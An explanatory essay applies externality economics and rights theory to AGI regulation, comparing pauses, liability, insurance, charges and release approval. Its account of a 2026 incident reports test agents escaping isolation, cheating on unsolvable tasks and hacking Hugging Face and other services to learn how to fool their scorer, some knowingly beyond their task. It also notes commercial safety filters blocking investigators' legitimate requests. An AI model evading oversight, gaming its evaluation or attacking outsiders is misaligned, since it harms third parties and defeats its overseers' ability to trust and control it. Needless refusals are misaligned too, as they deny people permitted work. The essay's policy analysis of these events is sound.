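# Externalities of AGI development: what regulation should target besides a pause

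## What externalities and pauses are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People who write about policy call them frontier developers because they train the most capable AI models. Their customers and investors have agreed to deal with them and can stop. Most of the people who would be hurt by an accident with a powerful model have made no such agreement, nor have those who lose work to AI or live beside a data centre. Much of the debate over how to regulate AGI development is about these outsiders. One proposal is to halt development temporarily. Others would let it continue but try to prevent the harm or make the companies pay for it.

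### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a decision and that the decision-maker neither pays nor earns. The usual example is factory smoke. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou listed what smoke cost the residents of large towns: damaged buildings and vegetables, laundry and cleaning bills, and extra artificial light. Factory owners did not pay these costs, so the costs gave them no financial reason to burn less coal or fit better chimneys.

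Externalities can also be good. Pigou thought the most important case was scientific research, whose results other people copy or build on without paying. AI companies produce benefits of this kind too, and a regulator who counted only the harms would slow them down too much.

A recent AI case is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack. The owners of those systems were in the position of Pigou's townspeople. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars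 of damage.

The risk of harm can be a cost to the people exposed to it before any harm happens. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in a hundred chance of $300 billion in damage. The expected loss, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, is then $3 billion. If the developer pays none of this, outsiders bear the cost, even in a year when nothing goes wrong. Internalising the cost means making the developer bear it.

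### Charging for the harm, or bargaining over it

Pigou saw that the factory and its customers could not solve the problem by rewriting their contract, because the people breathing the smoke were not parties to it. He proposed that the state tax activities that harm third parties and subsidise those that help them. He gave the examples of special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that motorists wore out. A tax equal to the harm that an activity does to others is now called a Pigouvian tax.

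CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* gives the example of banana plantations that use a pesticide that runs into the sea and kills fish. Bananas sell for $400 a ton, and the plantations grow 80,000 tons a year, the point at which one more ton would cost them more than it earns. When the fishermen's losses are counted, the best output is only 38,000 tons. At that level, the last ton costs the plantations $295 to grow and costs the fishermen another $105. CORE Econ therefore derives a tax of $105 a ton. This leaves the growers with $295 for each ton they sell, so they cut back to 38,000 tons without being ordered to. To set the tax, the government needs to know what the pesticide costs the fishermen, which is often the hard part in practice.

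Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought economists had been too quick to reach for such remedies. He pointed out that stopping a factory from harming its neighbours harms the factory, so one has to work out which harm is worth avoiding. He then argued that the two sides could often settle this between themselves. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs. The herd therefore ends up the same size under either rule, though the law still decides who pays whom, which matters a good deal to the farmer.

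All this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. In the banana case they might be bearable. On CORE Econ's figures, cutting output to 38,000 tons would cost the plantations about $2.2 million a year in profit and save the fishermen somewhat under $8 million, so before transaction costs, any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. Even so, CORE Econ has to assume that each side has one representative who can make a binding agreement for everyone on that side, and that the fishermen can find the money.

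AI development can affect far more people. Suppose a project is worth $30 billion to its developer but imposes an expected loss of $5 on each of eight billion people. The total loss is $40 billion, so the project should not go ahead. But nobody has much reason to negotiate over $5, and everyone can hope that others will do it for them. If finding people, explaining the risk and collecting their agreement costs even $10 per person, the bargain costs $80 billion, twice the loss it was meant to prevent. No bargain is made, and the project goes ahead because the law allows it.

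Bargaining costs can also block a project that should go ahead. If each of the eight billion people had a legal veto and the project were worth $100 billion, the developer could cover everyone's loss and keep $60 billion, but collecting the consents would cost more than that. Coase concluded more generally that when bargaining is expensive, the law's starting rule affects what happens as well as who pays.

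The number of parties is only one obstacle to bargaining. The parties also need to know what the harm is and who has a right to be free of it. CORE Econ gives the example of DuPont, a chemical company that made Teflon in West Virginia using PFOA, which got into local water. For many years only the company knew anything about the effects, so its neighbours could not bargain over them. In 2017 DuPont settled more than 3,550 lawsuits for $671 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Frontier developers likewise know far more about their unreleased models than anyone those models might harm.

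*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who otherwise favours free markets, ranks externalities by how hard they are to resolve. Neighbours can bargain with a noisy bakery. Smog has too many sources for a city's residents to bargain with, but their government can regulate it. Global pollution requires agreement between governments, and AI risk adds long delays and disagreement over whether any danger exists. A reader's comment beneath the essay argues that bargaining depends on property rights, which depend on governments, so an AI system that overthrew governments would also remove the courts where people could bring claims. This concern applies only to extreme cases, since a hacked company, for example, can still sue.

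Coase thought government regulation was most likely to help when many people are involved, as with smoke pollution. AI risk meets that condition about as fully as any problem could. But Coase did not think regulation always helps. Officials make mistakes and come under political pressure, general rules get applied to cases they do not fit, and sometimes regulating a harm costs more than putting up with it. The remaining question is which regulations are worth their cost.

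### What a pause would stop

A developer trains a model, uses it in its own work (internal deployment) and may then release it to customers. Proposals that newspapers group together as "slowing AI" apply to different steps in this sequence.

| Measure | Training | Release and use | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Stops above a set level | Usually stops above the same level | Only if lawmakers repeal it |
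| Pause | Stops above a set level | Existing models stay on sale and in use | On a date, or when a condition is met |
| Conditional halt | Continues until a trigger, such as a failed safety test, then stops | Depends on the rule; may stop too | When the problem is fixed |
| Pacing | Continues more slowly | Continues, with delays or limits on some uses | When the rules lapse |

A pause stops the training of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, either for a set time or until a condition is met. It doesn't affect models that already exist, so an agent already in use could still attack somebody's systems during a pause. A ban has no end date and normally covers more. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a push by the American senator Bernie Sanders both to force a pause and to ban the most advanced AI.

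A conditional halt, unlike a pause, starts only when a particular event occurs, so its effect depends on what the event is and who decides that it has happened. OpenAI has said that it will support international approaches to determining when development should "slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a conditional halt of a kind, though Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

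Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. The line between pacing and pausing is less clear in practice than in the table. Anthropic's pacing measures of November 2026 include a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, which restricts one use of the model but not training. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the measures also include a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, so this delay amounts to a short pause by one company.

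Critics who want a full stop regard pacing as fundamentally different. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 does not help much if the car is still heading for the edge. Amodei would reply that researchers can use the extra time to see further ahead. Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger lies in the speed of development or its direction.

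### The other instruments

Coase opened by listing three standard answers to a factory whose smoke harms its neighbors: make the owner pay damages, tax the smoke, or keep the factory out of residential districts. Most of the instruments available for AI derive from these. Liability lets people who were harmed recover damages from the developer. Compulsory insurance makes the developer arrange in advance for someone else to pay those damages if the developer cannot. Charges, including Pigouvian taxes, put a price on a harmful activity whether or not anyone sues. Release approval bars a developer from offering a model to users until the model passes tests or the developer obtains permission. Rules for internal work govern what a developer may do with a model in its own laboratory, even if it never releases the model.

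### The dispute in autumn 2026

For years the call to slow down came mainly from outside the large laboratories. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his case for pacing. Berkowitz recounts that the heads of three rivals endorsed it within nine hours: Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. None of the four was asking for a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and Altman said much the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

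David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, answered that the companies were free to slow down by themselves and should "stop pretending" that they needed a regulatory approval process that would replace product liability. Josh Marshall, who quotes him in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, has a low opinion of Sacks but agrees that liability matters, because he thinks the big technology companies have a history of leaving costs to others. Whether suing after the harm is done is enough depends heavily on the kind of harm.

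Trump rejected the slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer, though the text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation while describing a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A pause would cost the company he runs a great deal, and his reasons, chiefly that authoritarian states would build the technology first, need to be tested on their merits.

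A legislator who starts from the harms rather than from a preferred remedy would first sort them by who bears them, since a higher electricity bill and an engineered pandemic call for different laws. The legislator would then decide which risks a company may impose if it pays for them and which it may not impose even if it pays. The next step is to assess a pause by comparing its cost with the risk it would remove, and by asking whether anyone could enforce it and what developers would do with the time. After that come liability and ways to ensure that damages are paid, then charges for steadier costs such as power, pollution and lost work. The last step is to consider approval before release and rules for the laboratory, for harms that no later payment could put right.

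## Sorting the harms by who bears them

People blame AI development for hacked servers, higher electricity bills and lost jobs, and some fear that it will end in catastrophe. Only some of these complaints are about externalities, and a remedy for one can be useless or damaging for another. Three questions help to sort them.

1. Does the harm fall on someone outside the contract, meaning someone who never agreed with the developer to run the risk?
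2. Is it a real loss, or does it only shift income from one person to another through prices?
3. Does existing law already make the developer pay?

The case for new regulation is strongest where an outsider suffers a real loss and the developer pays little or nothing for it. Other harms can matter just as much but need different remedies, such as consumer protection or unemployment benefits.

The contract matters because prices already protect customers to some extent. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer selling to households that may be hurt by their own use of a product or by other people's. Suppose a subscription is worth $20 a month to a user who also expects it to do him $5 of harm. He will pay at most $15, so the developer has a reason to reduce the harm. The harm that outsiders expect does not lower the price in this way. The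 developer in the model is itself one household among many, and it counts only its own share of the external harm. If each sale does one cent of harm to each of a million households, the total is $10,000, but the developer counts only one cent.

Customers can also misjudge a product because of bias or bad information, and then its price does not fall as it should. Guerreiro and colleagues call the harms to these customers "internalities". A complaint against OpenAI by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges harms to both outsiders and users. It says that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, whose victims were outsiders, and encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves. Florida is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, which fits the harm to users more naturally than the harm to the people who were shot.

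We ask about prices because competition hurts people all the time. If a second bakery opens and the price of a loaf drops from $5 to $4, the first baker loses a dollar on each loaf and the customer gains it. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and do not normally think anyone should have to pay for it. The noise of the new bakery's ovens is different because the neighbours lose sleep and no one gains what they lose.

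Whether the developer already pays for a harm is partly a practical matter. The victim needs a legal claim and must identify and prove who caused the harm, and the developer needs enough money to pay.

| Harm | Falls on outsiders? | Real loss or price effect? | Does the developer already pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in training or testing | Yes | Real loss | Possibly, if the victim can trace and prove it |
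| Misuse by third parties | Yes | Real loss | Often not; the criminal is the first person to sue |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Yes, almost everyone | Real loss | At most, what the company is worth |
| Pressure on rivals to hurry | Yes, through the rivals' extra risks | Lost sales are a shift of income; extra risk is real | No |
| Power and pollution | Yes | Dearer power is mostly a price effect; pollution is real | In part, through power bills and environmental rules |
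| Displaced work | Yes | Mostly a price effect | No |

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company's later post-mortem said the affected customer data consisted of five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging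 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that by late July OpenAI had found four other services its agents had breached, and that Sam Altman told reporters there could be more.

OpenAI states that the events did not affect its customers' data or the working of its products, so its customers had no reason to pay less or leave on that account. Hugging Face was a supplier to OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face still counts as an outsider here, because a contract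 to host files does not include consent to be attacked.

The harm was also a real loss. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, while its staff worked around the clock. It advised its users to replace their access tokens, which took them some time. The disclosure gives no total in dollars, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. That request was for help with future attacks, so the figure is a poor measure of what this one cost.

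More is known about OpenAI's own costs. The company used 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Experts consulted by Forlini valued this at $4 million to $15 million, some of which may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. OpenAI also delayed some training and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to take the matter seriously without a court order. But none of this spending reimbursed Hugging Face. Neither did the $1 billion that OpenAI committed in September to help operators of essential American services defend themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

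The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in their experiments. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

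Many of the agents had unintentionally been given problems with no solution. They soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but saw a risk that the automated scorer would detect it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some recognised that this was outside their task and did it anyway. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores. It harmed Hugging Face without benefiting OpenAI.

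METR's report is better evidence of why the attack happened than of how much damage it did. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, notes in a summary with the same title that the extent of the break-in was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact confidential material, although METR says the unexplained redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

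Who pays for the harm is less clear. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the model was its own. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. The lawsuit that followed came from a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which filed it in California on 29 September. LASST argues that OpenAI's "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is an unfair business practice (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants an order against future hacking, which would not compensate Hugging Face for this break-in. OpenAI says the case is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

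Under a California law signed in 2025, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. So existing law may well make a developer pay for an accident like this one, but a victim could not be sure of compensation.

Such incidents do not seem confined to OpenAI. Forlini reports that Anthropic checked its records after the breach and found three unrelated cases of its AI doing the same thing. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents, though these can be far less serious than a break-in.

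### Misuse, and pressure on rivals to hurry

When a criminal uses a model to commit fraud or attack a hospital, an outsider suffers a real loss. The law first holds the criminal liable, but he may be anonymous, abroad or broke. The victim then bears the loss unless the developer is liable too. Without developer liability, a safeguard that would have stopped the crime costs the developer money and mostly benefits other people.

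Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Regulators setting rules against misuse should therefore count the legitimate work those rules block as well as the crimes they prevent.

Pressure on rivals is harder to classify. If one developer releases a model early and takes customers from another, sales only move between the two. But if the second developer cuts its safety testing to catch up, it adds to the risk for everybody else. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that competition could keep companies racing even if all of them saw the danger and would give up a good deal of wealth to reduce it. The essay applies this to employees too, arguing that someone who resigns in protest is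 replaced. A commenter objects that this excuse is weaker for a chief executive, who controls how the company spends its resources.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Two developers are each deciding whether to spend six months on extra testing. If both do it, each loses $0.2 billion from the delay. If only one does, it loses $2 billion, including $1.8 billion in sales that go to its rival. Suppose that skipping the tests adds $1 billion to the expected harm a developer does to the public, and that the law makes the developer pay that full amount.

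If the rival tests, a developer that skips the tests gains $1.8 billion in sales and pays $1 billion in damages, a net gain of $0.8 billion. If the rival skips them, testing alone costs $2 billion and saves only $1 billion. Each developer therefore does better by skipping whatever the other does, and both lose $1 billion when they could have lost $0.2 billion by testing. Full liability fails here because most of the cost of testing alone is business lost to the rival, which is a cost to the company but not to society. With these figures, a rule that made both test would leave both better off and the public safer. If skipping the tests added $3 billion to the expected harm instead of $1 billion, liability alone would be enough.

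### Power, pollution and displaced work

A large data centre can push up the price of electricity for everyone on the same grid. Power generators gain most of what households lose from the higher price, so this harm is largely a transfer. But if the utility builds new lines for the data centre and spreads the bill over all its customers, households pay for equipment that the developer uses. Exhaust from a data centre's generators causes a real loss of the kind Pigou described. Developers already bear some of these costs through power bills and environmental rules, and regulators could aim charges at the rest.

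When AI displaces workers, much of their loss is somebody else's gain. The loss still looks like an obvious externality, because the workers are rarely the developer's customers and never agreed to it. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a job, and an AI service does the same job for $30, which is what it costs to run. The client switches and saves $70. The translator finds other work that pays $60 for the same hours, so she is $40 worse off. The client's gain exceeds her loss by $30, because the AI has freed time worth $60 at a cost of $30. A charge on the developer equal to her lost $100 fee would raise the price of the AI service to $130, so the client would stay with the translator and the $30 net gain would disappear.

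A government can still decide that the translator deserves help and pay for it out of general taxation, but the reason would be fairness, and it would apply equally if she had lost her work to a foreign competitor or a change of fashion.

Economists do count displaced work as a market failure in some circumstances, such as when pay cannot adjust. Suppose the translator can find no other work, and her free time is worth only $10 to her. If she could cut her fee to $25, she would keep the client and both would be better off than if the AI did the job. But if a pay agreement holds her fee at $100, the client switches to the AI and saves $70 while she loses $90, leaving society $20 worse off. Such a loss is more likely when many people with the same skills lose their jobs at once. It would also be more likely with AGI, which by definition could do most of the other intellectual jobs she might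 move to.

Another reason is that hardly anyone can buy insurance against their occupation disappearing, although many workers would want it. Losing half an income harms one family more than the same money helps when it is spread over thousands of customers, so gains and losses that cancel out in dollars may not cancel out in welfare. Slowing automation down or taxing it could then leave people better off on average, even if it made the economy smaller. A third reason is that when a worker stays unemployed, the government loses her income tax, and neither the employer nor the developer takes that into account.

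### Benefits that spill over

The same questions apply to benefits. Amodei, whose company sells AI, believes that it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, the benefits would be enormous, but not all of them would be externalities. A patient who buys a new drug is a party to the sale, and the seller earns something from it even if the patient would have paid ten times as much. If the drug also stops him infecting his neighbours, their benefit is an externality because they don't pay for it.

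Medical knowledge spills over much further, like the scientific research Pigou had in mind. A developer whose model helped find the cause of a disease may earn only its usual fee, no matter how many laboratories build on the discovery. Patents let inventors collect only some of the value for a time, and they generally do not cover basic facts about nature.

The Hugging Face incident produced smaller examples. After the commercial models refused to help, the company analysed the attack on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Attackers can download it too, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it. Hugging Face and OpenAI also published accounts that other companies could learn from without having an accident of their own. Companies may share less of this information than would be good for everyone, since they bear the embarrassment and others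 get much of the benefit. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting its report, although it stands by its conclusions.

If a safety test delays a model by three months, the regulator should count the loss as the value of having the medical benefits three months sooner, not the whole value of AI to medicine. A developer's contribution to medicine also does not excuse it from compensating a hacked company, because the company it damaged may have gained nothing from the research.

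### When the loss is larger than the company

Catastrophic loss of control means AI systems acting against people's wishes on too large a scale for anyone to stop in time. As in the Hugging Face incident, outsiders would suffer a real loss, but no developer could pay for it. The same is true of the worst kinds of misuse. For example, the AI policy writer Dean Ball imagined a criminal using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the passage and builds a model on it.

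If a developer worth $800 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. But the company can lose at most its own value, so its share of the expected loss is only $0.8 billion a year. The other $4.2 billion, or 84% of the total, falls on other people. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the probability.

This affects what the company will spend on safety. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster. It reduces society's expected loss by $2.5 billion, so it is worth having. But it saves the company only $0.4 billion, so a company that cared only about money would reject it. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court could award and so is not fully deterred by them. Compulsory insurance is one way to narrow the gap between the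 company's expected loss and society's.

The 84% comes from comparing the value of the company with the size of the loss. It does not depend on the 0.1% probability, because a higher or lower probability would change both expected losses in proportion. But if a smaller disaster caused $300 billion in damage, the company could in principle pay for all of it, and liability would work as long as the victims could win in court.

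Baker thinks that even $800 billion overstates what a company like this could pay in damages. Much of its value is goodwill, which would vanish in a crisis, so Baker supposes that $400 billion in claims would be enough to bankrupt it. With that limit, outsiders would bear 92% of the expected loss in the example above.

Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent catastrophes. Baker replies that the incentive is substantial but still too small, and that the shortfall in safety spending is less extreme than the 92% suggests. Baker's own calculation uses a 1 in 10,000 probability of catastrophe, which gives an expected loss of $500 million to society and $40 million (8%) to the company. If the first dollars spent on safety achieve the most, as Baker assumes, the company would choose to spend $13.3 million. That is 38% of the $35.2 million it would spend if it faced the whole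 loss. The 38% depends on how quickly the returns to safety spending fall, which Baker assumed for illustration.

People at these companies and their families would be among the victims of a large enough catastrophe, which gives them a non-financial reason for caution that doesn't depend on the courts. But as in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, they would bear only a tiny part of the total harm. If they are also more optimistic than everyone else about the risk, as that model assumes, they will give even that part too little weight.

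## Deciding whether the risk may be compensated or must be forbidden

Suppose a neighbour takes your car for a day without asking, brings it back undamaged and leaves $200 on the seat. You would have lent it for $50, so you are better off, but he has still wronged you because it was your decision whether to lend it. People exposed to the risks of AI development can make the same complaint, whatever the size of the harm, and compensation does not fully answer it.

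A legislator can judge a risk by efficiency or by rights. A project is efficient if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. A project that earns its developer $30 billion and costs outsiders $20 billion is efficient even if the outsiders receive nothing. A legislator who judges by rights asks whether anyone may impose the risk on other people without their permission. Neither test is adequate alone. Under the efficiency test, a company could risk strangers' lives whenever the total gains were large enough. A strict right not to be put at risk would rule out driving to work, since any driver might hit someone who never agreed to the risk.

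### Property rules, liability rules and bans

Lawyers' standard way of combining the two tests comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). The law must first decide who holds a right, for example whether residents have a right to clean air or a factory has a right to pollute it. It must then protect that right in one of three ways.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy the right without the holder's consent by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. If the right is inalienable, the holder may not sell it. All three can apply to one house. The owner can turn down a private buyer, but the government can take the house at an official price, and a sale the owner agrees to while drunk is invalid.

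Liability rules avoid the cost of getting everyone's consent and stop people from holding out for a higher price. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total, and the 100,000 townspeople would pay $100 each, or $10 million in total. But if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, the price goes above $10 million and the park isn't created.

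Calabresi and Melamed set out four rules for a polluting factory and discuss inalienability as a further option. All five have equivalents in AI policy.

| Rule | Who decides whether the work goes ahead | Who pays | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' right, property rule | Each person exposed | The developer, at a price each person accepts | A personal veto over training |
| Outsiders' right, liability rule | The developer | The developer, at a price a court sets | Damages |
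| Developer's right, property rule | The developer | Outsiders, if they want it to stop | No regulation |
| Developer's right, liability rule | Outsiders, through their government | Outsiders, at an official price | A pause with compensation for developers |
| Inalienable right | The legislature | Nobody can buy an exemption | A pause or ban without compensation |

An uncompensated pause works like a temporary rule of inalienability, because people cannot sell their share of the protection while it lasts. A woman in Ohio could not sell hers to OpenAI, for example, even if she would accept $100 for it.

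Calabresi and Melamed give two relevant reasons for such a rule. There may be so many victims that no one could afford to compensate them, which would make it wasteful to set up a system for calculating compensation. Or there may be no acceptable way to put a price on the harm. They also mention the worry that future generations may inherit a damaged environment that they cannot repair. The first reason applies only if the harm clearly exceeds the benefit, and people dispute whether this is true of AGI. The second applies even when nobody knows which is larger, but the legislature must then decide without a monetary estimate of the harm.

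They also explain why a thief cannot simply pay for what he took. He knew whose property he wanted and could have made an offer. Letting him pay afterwards would turn every property rule into a liability rule. A careless driver cannot make an offer beforehand because he does not know whom he will hit. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to the driver's case, because OpenAI did not choose the victim. A developer that ordered its agents to break in would be in the thief's position, and damages alone would be too mild.

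### Nozick on fear and death

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick began with individual rights and a strong presumption in favour of liberty. He pictured a boundary around each person and asked whether others may cross it if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the person no worse off.

His first objection to allowing this is that the person who crosses the boundary keeps all of the gain. If a company would pay up to $100 to do something to you and you would accept $20, a negotiated price could be anywhere in between, but full compensation always gives you $20.

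Nozick's second objection is that people would live in fear. A man might gladly accept a broken arm for $2,000. But if someone told him they might break his arm in the next month, and promised him $2,000 if they did, he would spend the month on edge. Many others would feel the same fear without ever having an arm broken, and no one would compensate them. Nozick thought this gave the public a legitimate interest in prohibiting assault. Being told that someone may borrow your car and pay for it does not cause the same fear.

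Nozick was willing to allow some boundary crossings without consent, provided that people do not fear them and the victims receive compensation afterwards. His reason was that where transaction costs rule out consent in advance, a ban would also prevent acts whose benefits could easily cover compensation for the damage. He admitted that he had no precise principle for deciding which acts were beneficial enough.

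For acts that might cause harm, Nozick listed three options: prohibit the act, allow it and compensate the people actually harmed, or allow it and compensate everyone exposed. The second is much cheaper to run, but it does not work when the harm is death, because the victim cannot receive the money. Nozick suggested that people could sell their claim to compensation while they were alive. If a victim's estate would receive $5 million and the chance of death is one in a million, a company might pay up to $5 for the right to collect. He conceded that this would not fully compensate anyone who died.

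This solution also works only if some people survive, because someone has to pay the $5 million and a court has to enforce the payment. Nobody would buy a claim that was payable only if everyone were dead, so even Nozick's partial remedy is worthless in the worst case of lost control.

He also considered people who could not pay for the harm they might do. He argued that if the state forbids an epileptic to drive, the people made safer should compensate him, because almost everyone drives and he is at a serious disadvantage without a car. But he thought they would owe nothing to a manufacturer who had to give up an unusually dangerous process and could make a profit in other ways. By that reasoning, a frontier developer that could still sell its existing models would have no claim to compensation for a pause.

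Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the larger project this chapter belongs to fails at every step. But a legislator can accept Nozick's points about fear and death without accepting his theory of the state. It is more troublesome that Nozick, as he acknowledged, could not say how small a probability of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights, because a regulator has to choose a number.

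### Judging a risk before or after it falls

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether each person affected could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They compare individual people's complaints and do not add up many small benefits to outweigh one person's death. This comparison is simple enough when everyone knows who will be hurt, but when nobody knows, contractualists disagree about whether to judge the risk from the position people are in beforehand (ex ante) or the position some of them will be in afterwards (ex post).

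Johann Frick defends the first view with an example that Rüger (2018) describes and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it, because he could tell every parent that it was the better bet for their child. If the choice is judged afterwards, a child who dies has the strongest complaint, which favours the first vaccine.

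Rüger replies with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but leave each hostage with a disfigurement that lowers the value of their life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. A shot at that box then gives each of them an expected value of 9.62, against 9.52 for shots at the others, so Frick's view requires sacrificing the person in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make that right. The objection seems a good one, because not knowing who the victims will be is a poor reason to treat their deaths as less serious.

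It also matters when compensation is paid. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people face the same one-in-a-million risk. An airline could pay each of them $0.50 in advance or pay $500,000 to each person the debris hits. Either way, it would expect to spend $5 million. Before anyone is hit, Jeb has no reason to prefer the second arrangement, and he would prefer the first if the advance payment were $1. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after he loses his arm that the dollar was his compensation.

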